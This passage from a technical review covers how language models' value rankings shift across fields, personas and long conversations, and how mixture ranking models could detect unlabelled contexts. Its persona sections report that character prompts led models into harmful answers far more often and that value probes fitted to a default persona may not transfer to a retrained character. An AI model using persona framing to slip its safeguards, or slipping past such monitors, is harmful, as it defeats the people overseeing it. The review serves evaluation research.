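Hedonism's win rate was 49.4% in healthcare, compared with 28.2% overall. The overall figure includes healthcare, so hedonism must have averaged about 24.7% in the other six fields. Self-direction also rose in healthcare, which the organisation attributes to the importance of patients' autonomy. Because win rates always average 50%, other values had to fall, and achievement, benevolence, conformity and security each lost about ten points.

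Haiku's pooled order has a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with its healthcare order and 0.95 with its defence order. The healthcare and defence orders correlate at only 0.71 with each other, because self-direction and conformity each differ by four places. A pooled order averages the fields, so comparing each field with it makes the fields look more alike than they are.

### Repeating a prompt and changing the story

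The organisation also measured how consistent the choices were in four of the seven fields: defence, healthcare, education and personal care. When it repeated a prompt, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. They made the same choice in all five stories for a condition only 57.4% to 69.2% of the time.

Random choices would agree in all five stories about 6% of the time, so the models do have preferences. Five choices between two options always include at least three that agree, so the organisation's other finding, that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case, can't count as evidence of this.

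The two main scores are not comparable either, because five answers have more chances to differ than two. If the five stories split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs of stories lead to different choices. If they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Two stories for the same condition therefore led to different choices 12% to 26% of the time, depending on the model and how the stories split. Repeating the same prompt led to different choices 1.4% to 8.3% of the time. Changing the story therefore affected choices more than repeating the prompt did, but the difference is smaller than the main scores suggest.

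*AI Integrity* (2026), which sets out the ideas behind PRISM, classes this combination of high repeatability and low agreement across stories as a real but "surface-level" value hierarchy. This matters for comparisons between fields because moving from healthcare to defence also changes the story. Random differences between stories largely average out over the 81 conditions in which each value appears in a field, but if defence stories consistently make one value look better, adding more stories of the same kind won't correct that.

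A difference of a few points between fields is therefore weak evidence of a different priority. Security's result in defence is much stronger evidence, since it won more than 95% of its comparisons in six models. However, agreement across stories was lowest for pairs of similar values such as security and universalism, the two values that compete for first place in most fields.

### Each model writes its own dilemmas

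A model asked to set power against benevolence might write about a hospital administrator who wants more status and, for defence, a commander who must keep control of a weapon. The model would probably choose power more often in the second story, even if it weighed the two values the same way in both fields. Hedonism could rank higher in healthcare for a similar reason, because pleasure in a medical story may well mean relief from pain.

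The organisation acknowledges that a model may write stories in which the value it favours looks more justified. Using five stories per condition only partly addresses this, since the same model writes all five. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In defence, power won 65.9% of the time for Grok and 11.9% for Claude Haiku, but the two models were judging different dilemmas.

Two other studies give reason to take this seriously. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and Kleinberg, 2026) examined questions with no right answer, such as what to name a child. When a model both listed the options and ranked them, the two stages interacted in unexpected ways. In *STONIC* (2026), all 17 model configurations that met the reporting criteria preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives written for the test, even after the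 researchers discounted choices that changed with the order of the options. A PRISM model writes both sides of its dilemma, so a preference for its own text doesn't automatically favour either value. It could favour one if the model writes that side more as it would naturally answer.

One solution is to separate writing the dilemmas from answering them, as Chiu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. The AI Integrity Organization recommends adding a set of pre-written scenarios that are the same for every model. A more direct test would be to swap the dilemmas between models. If Grok still favoured power when it answered Haiku's defence dilemmas, the stories Grok wrote would be a less likely explanation for that preference.

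Outsiders can't easily run that test because the organisation does not release the scenario texts, scoring algorithms or threshold values. But *AI Integrity and the PRISM Framework* (2026) reports that the complete dataset from the organisation's earlier pilot, with 113,400 responses from ten models, is public. The current results appear in a working paper from the organisation, which owns the benchmark and offers evaluations with it, so independent replication would be especially useful.

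### A second run with a different design

A companion paper, *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026), offers a partial check with results for seven models, six of which also appear in the eight-model study. The seven-model run used 15 levels of severity and four timeframes, with one dilemma for each condition. All six shared models had the same top value in both runs.

Power's position was much less stable. Lee reports that all seven models ranked it ninth or tenth overall, but in the eight-model study Grok ranked it fifth, and Mimo and GPT-5 Nano ranked it seventh. The change in study design therefore moved power at least four places in Grok's ranking, more than the switch to defence moved it for any model. Under the framework, power among a model's top five values is a warning sign, so Grok's overall ranking would trigger the warning in the eight-model study but not in the seven-model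 one.

Lee argues that a model can look safe in aggregate and still have a risky order of values in one field. The defence table supports this in principle, since the value of power ranks seventh overall for Mimo but fourth in defence. But the paper overstates how often the top value changes. It says that six of the seven models shift their top value to security in defence, but four already had security first overall, so at most three could have shifted.

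One of the proposed warning signs can't work as described. It depends on value entropy, which measures how evenly a model's wins are spread over the ten values. If p is a value's share of all wins,

entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 3.32 if every value wins equally often. Because every value meets every other the same number of times, the minimum is 2.96, the score of a model that follows one strict order without exception. Entropy fell in defence for all eight models, by 0.027 for Haiku and up to 0.069 for Grok. Grok's fall took it about a third of the way from its overall score to the minimum, so its order became noticeably more rigid.

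The warning is supposed to appear when entropy in one field is no more than 70% of overall entropy. Even if overall entropy were at its maximum of 3.32, the field's entropy would have to be about 2.32 or less, which is below the lowest possible score. Yet Lee lists the warning for the value rankings of both Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. Either Lee calculates entropy differently, or the reported warnings are wrong.

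### Real dilemmas from four subreddits

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of models writing their own dilemmas by using ones that people had faced. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between the two options in each of 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums. In one post, the writer is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

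The researchers used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, which produced 2,288 distinct values. They clustered these into four broad values: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. These roughly match Schwartz's four families. They calculated each value's win rate against each of the other three and averaged the results, first for all posts together and then for each forum.

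The pooled and separate rankings both place growth above benevolence. Growth had the higher win rate for every model in every forum, by 6.9 to 34.5 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was DeepSeek in the men's forum, which had the fewest posts.

They disagree about growth and security. The table shows growth's win rate minus security's, in percentage points, with significant differences marked by an asterisk.

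| Forum | Posts | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5,728 | 4.5* | 8.5* | 6.3* |
| r/CareerAdvice | 1,760 | 13.4* | 15.0* | 17.6* |
| r/AskWomenAdvice | 3,095 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| r/AskMenAdvice | 389 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| r/FriendshipAdvice | 484 | 28.2* | 20.5 | 10.3 |

The pooled list ranks growth above security for all three models, but the two values were practically tied in r/AskWomenAdvice, which supplied more than half the posts. Much of the pooled lead comes from career advice, where growth was far ahead. The gaps were also large in the friendship forum, but it had so few posts that only GPT-4o's gap was significant.

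Chen and colleagues also compared the forums directly. Security's win rate was 5.8 to 9.2 points higher in the women's forum than in career advice, and growth's was 7.5 to 10.2 points lower. Both differences were significant for all three models. Of the 72 such comparisons, 12 showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce about four. The agreement between models is encouraging, but they all answered the same posts, so an unusual set of posts could have affected all of them.

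We also can't tell from real posts whether a model's priorities changed between forums. Someone on a career forum may be choosing between a dull job and a much better offer, while someone on a relationship forum may be deciding whether to leave a partner who frightens them. A model with fixed priorities could reasonably favour growth in the first case and security in the second. Trhlik and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the outcomes the same and changing only the writing task, and still found that the rankings changed.

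The friendship results may be an example of this. The win rate for Benevolence & Connection was 11 to 14 points lower in r/FriendshipAdvice than in r/AskWomenAdvice, a significant difference for every model. People often ask for advice about friendships that have gone wrong, which is a likelier explanation than models giving connection less priority when the subject is friendship.

The value labels are another source of uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels and accepted 92% of them, but accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one independently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, value rankings changed when physicians relabelled the cases. Labelling each Reddit option with a single value also leaves out any other reasons for choosing it.

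The two benchmarks' results differ most on benevolence. It ranked third or fourth for all seven models in Lee's companion study, including DeepSeek V3.2, but its nearest equivalent ranked last overall for all three models in the Reddit study, including the closely related DeepSeek V3.2-Exp. Differences in how the studies define and label the value may explain part of the gap. The kind of dilemma probably matters too, because benevolence in a professional story may mean protecting a patient or a colleague, while on Reddit it often means staying loyal to someone who makes the poster unhappy.

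## The same model under different personas

Playing a different character can also reorder a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities produced by their Sanders and Trump prompts barely correlated. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate utilities for seven personas, then examined the model's internal activity to see whether the personas share any of the mechanisms behind their choices.

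### Seven personas and 6,000 tasks

Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included everyday chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. The result is a ranking of tasks, so it reflects values only indirectly. For example, a model that ranks harmful requests last presumably gives some weight to avoiding harm.

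The default assistant had no persona prompt. For each of the other six personas, a paragraph before the tasks described the character. The evil persona, for instance, is Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and can't stand constructive work. Another persona, Aura, is an AI that believes it has inner experiences and dislikes being used as a tool.

The researchers fitted a Thurstonian scale to each persona's choices and calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for each pair of personas. Most correlations were weak and positive. The highest was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona. The correlation between the assistant and the evil persona was −0.146, so their preferences were nearly unrelated, with a slight tendency to be opposed.

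Noise can't explain correlations this low. Gilg and colleagues remeasured Gemma's utilities for 200 tasks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the results correlated at 0.975 with those measured with no prompt.

However, the researchers deliberately chose personas with different preferences. They tried 15 prompts on 500 tasks, grouped the personas by how similar their preferences were, and took one from each group. The low correlations show how far a prompt can move Gemma's preferences, but a typical persona prompt may move them much less.

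Pooling would hide the disagreement. Suppose an analyst puts the assistant's and the evil persona's utilities on the same scale and averages them. The average correlates with each persona at

√((1 − 0.146) / 2) = 0.65

It would look like a passable summary of both, even though they have almost nothing in common.

The tasks at the top and bottom of each list show how the personas differ by topic. For each persona, the table gives one of its three most preferred tasks and one of its three least preferred.

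| Persona | Preferred | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | Writing a comic story set in the world of a TV show | Bribing employees to leak information |
| Aura | Answering "Can stagnation be good?" | Making a table of five AI companies |
| Mathematician | Solving a problem about colliding steel balls | Writing a scene for a romantic comedy |
| Strategist | Analysing a game with two boxes | Planning a healthy diet |
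| Contrarian | Working out what a cube spinning 8 billion times a minute would do | Giving three tips for staying organised |
| Slacker | Saying whether sharks are mammals | Using data breaches to hijack accounts |
| Evil | Creating fictional documents and personal messages | Naming three types of renewable energy |

Most of this follows directly from the prompts. The mathematician's prompt describes creative writing as feeling like a waste of time, and the strategist's expresses contempt for helping people with everyday questions. So the separate rankings largely measure how well Gemma follows a description of someone's tastes.

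The slacker is a partial exception. Its prompt is only about avoiding effort, but its three least preferred tasks were all harmful requests, as were the default assistant's. Gemma's training against helping with such requests may have carried over into the new character. The slacker may also have ranked tasks such as hijacking accounts low because they would take too much effort.

### Reading a persona's preferences from internal activity

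Different rankings could come from separate mechanisms, or from one mechanism that responds to the active character. To find out which, Gilg and colleagues built a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal activity.

As Gemma processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of 5,376 numbers for every token. The researchers gave Gemma one task at a time with no persona prompt and recorded these numbers, called activations, about halfway through the network. They took them at the marker that closes the user's message, just before the model starts to answer. They then used 4,000 tasks to find the weights w and constant b that best predicted the assistant's utilities from the activations x:

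predicted utility = w · x + b

On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the assistant's utilities.

The researchers then put the evil persona's prompt in front of the tasks, recorded the new activations and applied the assistant's probe without refitting it. If the probe could detect only what the assistant would like, its predictions should correlate with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.146, or closer to zero if the probe was noisy. The actual correlation was +0.243. The evil prompt had changed Gemma's activations so that the assistant's probe partly predicted the evil persona's preferences.

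A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, so the prediction is poor. The probe also captures the assistant's preferences imperfectly, and its errors could happen to shift it towards the evil persona's preferences. But in all 42 combinations of one persona's probe and another persona's activations, the probe predicted the other persona's utilities better than the correlation between the two sets of utilities would suggest. The average correlation was about 0.44.

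Two other tests provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topic and added a compliant answer to each. With no persona prompt, the assistant's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. With the evil prompt, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A similar probe built on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a text is about, still scored the harmful versions lower, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal appeared only in Gemma. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank, but the harmful versions still scored lower.

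In the other test, they changed Gemma's activations directly, adding the probe's scaled weights for one task and subtracting them for the other. Switching a task from subtraction to addition raised the chance that Gemma chose it from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six prompted personas. This could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, which is evidence against the idea that the probe measures obedience to the persona prompt.

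These results support the view that Gemma's personas share some mechanisms for representing how desirable a task is. They don't show that the personas share a ranking, since personas could use the same mechanisms and still rank the same tasks very differently.

Personas don't fully share the mechanisms behind their choices either. When Gilg and colleagues applied one prompted persona's probe to another's activations, the predictions correlated at 0.67 on average with the first persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with the second's. When they removed the assistant's preference direction from Gemma's activations, about 98% of its choices stayed the same, so other parts of the model must also carry enough information to choose.

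Some researchers think every persona is a mask worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had its own ranking, traces of it should appear in the predictions for all personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for such traces after accounting for the two personas involved in each prediction. What remained most resembled the mathematician's utilities, followed by the assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's about as close. They conclude that there is no clear sign of a common ranking that all the personas are pulled towards. Such a ranking could still exist, since a linear probe could miss it.

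The sharing may also depend on how the model acquired the persona. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, probes did not transfer between the sadist and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so model size or the type of training could explain the difference. A developer who monitors a model with a probe fitted to its default persona can't assume the probe will still work if training has changed the character.

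### Assigned roles

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested values more directly by giving ten models roles in disputes that set Schwartz's ten values against each other. In one dispute, a country plans a water project that would secure its dominance over the region but devastate ecosystems downstream. A model responds without a role, as a national strategist, and as an international environmentalist. GPT-4o then rates from 1 to 6 how strongly each response expresses a value.

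For power, the strategist's response should score highest, the neutral one next and the environmentalist's lowest. Zhang and colleagues checked for the same order of supporting, neutral and opposing roles for each of the ten values in each of the ten models. It held in 93 of the 100 combinations, with four ties and three small reversals. Random scores would produce the right order about 17 times. The average difference between the supporting and opposing roles was 2.46 points, ranging from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

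That is a large effect, but the prompts told the models to argue for one side, and a model can write a persuasive speech for a strategist without giving power any weight in its own decisions. Explicit instructions had an even stronger effect. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a single value as their supreme principle, that value rose to first place in all 20 cases. Without the instruction, power had ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max.

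The study's evidence that some values resist redirection comes from a separate test, where the researchers invited models to criticise a value instead of giving them a role. GPT-4o rated the responses from −2 (condemnation) to 2 (endorsement). Universalism averaged 0.79 and self-direction 0.57, and neither fell below zero for any model. Benevolence and security also averaged above zero, but each scored negative for half the models. The other six values scored negative for all ten models.

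The average for power stayed slightly below zero (−0.06) even when the researchers invited praise. The same models had readily argued for power in the role test, so a model can apparently argue for a value without endorsing it. Testing the models only in assigned roles would not have shown this difference.

### When the persona changes without being prompted

A prompted persona can fade as a conversation continues, as Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) found in *Stick to your Role!*, an early study of how stable models' values are across contexts. They had 21 models hold short conversations about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, then gave them a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Without a persona, the most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, ordered its values similarly after different topics, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for Llama 2 70B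 Chat.

They also had the models play characters from Tolkien's books and tested whether a character who scored higher than another on benevolence after a chat about grammar still did so after a chat about chess. Even Mixtral scored only 0.43 on this measure. As the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, the figure fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Each character's own order of values remained fairly stable between topics, but the characters became more alike. An evaluator who tests a persona only at the start of a conversation could therefore overestimate how different it will stay from other personas.

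These are old models, and a questionnaire measures how a model describes a character, which may not match what the model chooses. Later work has focused on the default assistant, whose character developers create through training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that this character might be unstable because developers never fully define it, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

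In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved from their default persona. They recorded each model's average activations when it answered normally and when it played hundreds of roles, from consultant to ghost. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how close any later response was to the default.

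They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the default when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near its default persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away. A therapy conversation may therefore contain some replies close to the default persona and others far from it.

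A change in a model's position on the assistant axis doesn't necessarily mean its values have changed. Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer a harmful question if their previous response was far from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Researchers can use the axis to help decide where a separate value ranking is worth fitting, but not as a substitute for that ranking.

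*CONTEXTECHO* (2026) appears to contradict the finding that coding keeps models in character. Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real working sessions with coding assistants, most of them software projects. At several points in a session, they copied the conversation and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

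A model might say it has no preferences after filler, but name Python and explain why after a coding session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant style. In the main comparison, based on one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after real work than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed.

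The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Assistant Axis | ContextEcho |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Simulated, up to 15 turns | Real, 28 to 2,484 user turns |
| Measure | Internal activations during normal replies | Rated style of answers to unrelated personal questions |
| Point of comparison | The model's default activations | The same questions after filler text |
| Coding | Slight drift | Drift in 17 of 23 models |

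The disagreement probably has more to do with the questions asked than with session length. In ContextEcho, the drift was already present at the first checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was still helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model's tastes and feelings. A model could behave like a normal assistant on every coding request and still answer personal questions more freely than it would in a new chat.

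The size of the effect in ContextEcho is also uncertain because it depends on which model rates the answers. With Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the main judge's ratings showed an average drift of 0.17 points across all 57 sessions, but another judge's ratings showed a small change in the opposite direction. Newer models varied widely, with Claude Opus 5 drifting by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

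ContextEcho's main limitation for studying value rankings is that it measures whether a model expresses preferences and reveals little about which ones it has. A model that says it prefers Python might also have chosen Python before the session if the researchers had forced it to pick. Repeating a set of forced choices at the same points in the session would show whether the model's ranking had changed.

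### Does a persona's ranking belong in the record?

Suppose a developer keeps a record of each model's values and updates it with every release. The developer must decide whether to include the value rankings a model produces when a prompt assigns it a different persona.

One reason to include rankings from other personas is that the default assistant is also a character. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model has no single set of values to discover because every prompt brings out some perspective. Showing GPT-3.5 encyclopedia paragraphs about different kinds of music, which have no obvious connection to values, significantly changed its questionnaire scores for nine of Schwartz's ten values. If the neutral prompt is one perspective among many, a record of only the default ranking leaves out much of what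 the model can do.

Misuse is a more practical reason. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that gave their three models characters likely to go along with harmful requests. The models gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions without a character. The default ranking would be a poor guide to the responses that people using such prompts could get.

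The case against is that much of a persona's ranking comes from the prompt. The Damien Kross persona prefers harmful tasks because Gilg and colleagues wrote that preference into it. If an instruction can put any value first, as it did for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, then a long enough list of personas would include almost every possible ranking for both models and would not distinguish them. It would also be hard to weight the personas in a pooled fit, since anyone can invent another one.

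A persona's ranking may not predict what the model does in character. Gemma's forced choices under the evil prompt suggested a character far more willing to cause harm than its behavior in an open-ended test did. In that test, Gemma with the evil prompt complied with none of the harmful requests until Gilg and colleagues altered its activations.

The objections are convincing reasons not to pool these rankings with the default one, but they don't justify leaving them out. A developer could keep the default ranking as the main entry and add a separate, labelled ranking for each persona its customers commonly use. It could also test every release with the same small set of persona prompts and record how far each prompt moves the ranking. If a prompt moved the ranking further in one release than in another, the difference would come from the model, because the prompts stay the same.

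Whether a model's values should change with its persona depends on how the model is used. Kovač and colleagues (2024) note that an assistant may be safer if its values stay the same across personas, while a model that simulates a population needs them to change. Two releases could have identical default rankings but differ greatly in how much those rankings change across personas, which would be a form of confined drift.

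With persona prompts, the analyst at least knows where one context ends and another begins. In the therapy conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the model's character shifted from one reply to the next, though the context label stayed the same. Even a ranking fitted only to therapy conversations would therefore mix choices made close to the default persona with choices made far from it.

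## Finding contexts that nobody has labelled

A mixture model gives each unobserved class of choices its own ranking. In principle, it could separate the therapy replies that stay close to the default persona from those that drift away, without anyone labelling them. Fang and colleagues call these models "notoriously difficult to analyze". Much of the difficulty depends on whether the analyst knows which choices share a context, even if nobody knows what that context is.

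### Why choices need to come in groups

If a language model chooses privacy over care in half of its dilemmas, you can't tell from the win rate alone whether it is indifferent between the two or favours privacy in one class of conversation and care in another, equally common class.

Pairs of choices from the same conversation can distinguish these cases. If the model chooses the value it ranks higher 90% of the time in each class, the probability that it chooses privacy both times is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

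| Two choices from one conversation | Indifferent model | Two opposed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy wins both | 25% | 41% |
| Care wins both | 25% | 41% |
| One win each | 50% | 18% |

Twenty conversations would often be enough to notice this. With two opposed classes, about 16 of the 20 should contain two matching choices. An indifferent model would produce at least 16 such conversations less than 1% of the time.

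Weaker preferences are much harder to detect. If each class picks its favourite only 60% of the time, the two choices in a conversation match 52% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 conversations. With ten choices per conversation, about 60 conversations are enough, because the number of privacy wins varies more between conversations than it would by chance.

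For a language model, a group could be all the choices made under one system prompt or in one conversation. A whole conversation may be too long, since Lu and colleagues found that a model's character can shift from one reply to the next. It is safer to group choices made from the same point in a conversation. Ding and colleagues' method, which asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation, would suit this.

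Every group should face the same dilemmas or a random selection from the same pool. Otherwise, conversations that happened to get dilemmas favourable to privacy would look like a privacy-favouring class. The dilemmas within a group should also differ. PRISM's models rarely changed their answer to a repeated prompt, so repeats would create agreement unrelated to any hidden context.

### The likelihood

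As before, w(h) is the share of groups in class h, and s(i, h) is the score of value i in that class. If group g belongs to class h, the probability of all its choices is the product of the usual Bradley–Terry probabilities:

P(g | h) = product over choices in g of 1 / (1 + exp(s(loser, h) − s(winner, h)))

Nobody knows the class, so the probability of the group's choices is an average over the classes:

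P(g) = sum over h of w(h) × P(g | h)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of P(g) over all groups. The sum over classes comes after the product over choices because all of a group's choices share a class. If every choice were its own group, the likelihood would depend only on each pair's overall win rate, and the information in the table above would disappear.

The formula also assumes that choices within a class are independent. If a model's earlier answers make its later ones more consistent with them, its choices will agree more than the formula predicts, and the fit may include spurious classes as a result.

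### Expectation-maximisation

If the analyst knew each group's class, the scores would follow from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to each class. If the analyst knew the scores, it would be easy to calculate each group's likely class. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. For each group, calculate the probability of each class, which is w(h) × P(g | h) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes.
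2. Refit each class's scores, counting every choice in proportion to its group's probability of belonging to that class.
3. Set each class's share to the average of its probabilities over all groups.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a model faces five privacy-versus-care dilemmas in each of six conversations, and privacy wins 5, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0 of them. Privacy wins 15 of the 30 dilemmas, so a pooled fit gives the two values equal scores. EM could start by assuming that half the conversations belong to a "privacy class", in which privacy wins 60% of the time, and half to a "care class", in which it wins 40%.

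The choices in a conversation with four privacy wins and one loss are (0.6/0.4)³ = 3.375 times as likely under the privacy class as under the care class. The probability that the conversation belongs to the privacy class is therefore 3.375/4.375, or 77%. The table shows this probability for all the conversations over three rounds.

| Privacy wins (of 5) | Conversations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
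|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Privacy's refitted win rate in the privacy class | | 74% | 85% | 86% |

To refit the privacy class in the first round, the analyst weights each conversation by its probability of belonging to that class. The weighted number of privacy wins is 5 × 0.88 + 8 × 0.77 + 2 × 0.23, or about 11. The weights add up to three conversations, or 15 choices, so the new win rate is 11.05/15 = 74%. Over later rounds, the privacy win rate settles at 86.5% in the privacy class and 13.5% in the care class.

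With more than two values, the second step needs a full Bradley–Terry fit. Zermelo's method still works, but each win from a group with a 77% probability of belonging to a class counts as 0.77 of a win in that class's fit. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) showed that most of the standard iterative methods for fitting such models are themselves forms of EM. The hidden quantities in these methods come from an imaginary race in which each value has a random arrival time and the earliest wins. If two values' times follow exponential distributions with rates a and b, the value with rate a wins with probability a / (a + b), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

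Hidden quantities can also represent careless answers. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each human rater a separate probability that a comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model. A mixture for language models could include a similar class for answers that depend on option order, so that position bias isn't mistaken for a separate set of values.

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the method can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. If both classes in the example had started at 50%, every conversation would have been equally likely to belong to either, and the refitted win rates would have stayed at 50%. More complicated data can produce several local optima, where any small change makes the fit worse even though a very different set of classes would fit better. The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starting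 points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. A class can also shrink to a handful of groups in which one value always wins, which leaves that value without a finite score.

### Clustering before fitting

Another approach assigns each group to a class first and then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each class. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) presents such a method for grouping people by their tastes. A typical person has compared only a few of the possible pairs, so two people with identical tastes may have no comparisons in common.

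Wu and colleagues reduce each person's choices to one number per value, its wins minus its losses. If privacy beats both care and creativity, and creativity beats care, then privacy scores 2, creativity 0 and care −2. These short lists contain much less noise than the full record of pairwise choices and keep most of the distance between classes. In their experiments, clustering the lists was more accurate than clustering the full records.

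They also proved that putting a few people in the wrong cluster has little effect on the fitted scores. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their guarantee requires a number of comparisons per class that grows with the number of classes times the number of values or people, whichever is larger. They used one part of the data for clustering and another for fitting scores to keep the two steps independent. Otherwise, chance patterns that helped define a cluster would also exaggerate its scores.

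Shah and Song (2018), in *Learning RUMs*, treat each group as a row of pairwise results, fill in missing pairs with zeros, and use principal component analysis to remove noise before clustering. The method doesn't require a Bradley–Terry model, and it estimates the number of classes as well as their members. They prove that it assigns every group to the correct class with high probability if the classes are far enough apart.

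However, the proof assumes that the method's two thresholds are set suitably. The distance threshold, for example, must be larger than any gap between members of the same class and smaller than any gap between classes. An analyst can't check this without knowing the classes. In typical cases, the number of comparisons the proof requires also grows faster than the number of items to the power of 5.5, so doubling the number of values would multiply it by at least 45.

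### When the classes can be recovered

A mixture is identifiable if different scores and shares always imply different probabilities for the data. If they don't, two analysts could report different classes that fit equally well, and no amount of extra data would show which is right.

In any mixture, swapping the names of two classes, along with their shares, doesn't change the predictions. This ambiguity is called label switching. It matters when a developer compares two versions of a model, because class 1 in the old version may correspond to class 2 in the new one. The developer has to match classes by their scores before looking for drift, and the match may be unclear if the scores have changed a lot.

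More serious ambiguity arises when the data contain only ungrouped pairwise choices. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, studied mixtures of a model that extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. It fills first place with a probability proportional to each item's strength, then fills second place in the same way from the remaining items, and so on. Suppose the data consist of rankings of the top l₁ items or fewer, and rankings of subsets with up to l₂ items. Zhao and Xia proved that a mixture of k classes is not identifiable if

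k ≥ (l₁ + l₂ + 1) / 2

With pairwise choices alone, l₁ is 0 and l₂ is 2, so the limit is 1.5 and any mixture of two or more classes fails.

Their counterexample uses classes that differ in the strength of one item while all the other items tie. Suppose privacy beats every other value 90% of the time in one class and 50% in another, and the classes are equally common. Privacy then wins 70% of the time overall. Two equally common classes with rates of 80% and 60% give the same figure, and so does a single class at 70%. All other pairs split evenly in each case, so it is impossible to tell from the win rates which mixture produced them, or whether there was more than one class.

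Longer rankings can solve the problem for two classes. Zhao and Xia proved that a mixture of two classes over at least four items is identifiable from any of the following:

- every group's top three items in order
- the top two in order, together with pairwise choices
- single choices from sets of two, three and four items
- full rankings of sets of four

An evaluator could therefore ask a language model to rank four values that conflict in one dilemma. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether the same guarantee can hold for three or more classes.

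*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a more encouraging result for pairwise choices. If there are two classes and at least five items, and the analyst knows the exact win rate of every pair, the scores and shares are unique up to label switching for almost all mixtures. The exceptions have measure zero, so a mixture chosen at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. This is compatible with Zhao and Xia's theorem, which requires identifiability without exceptions.

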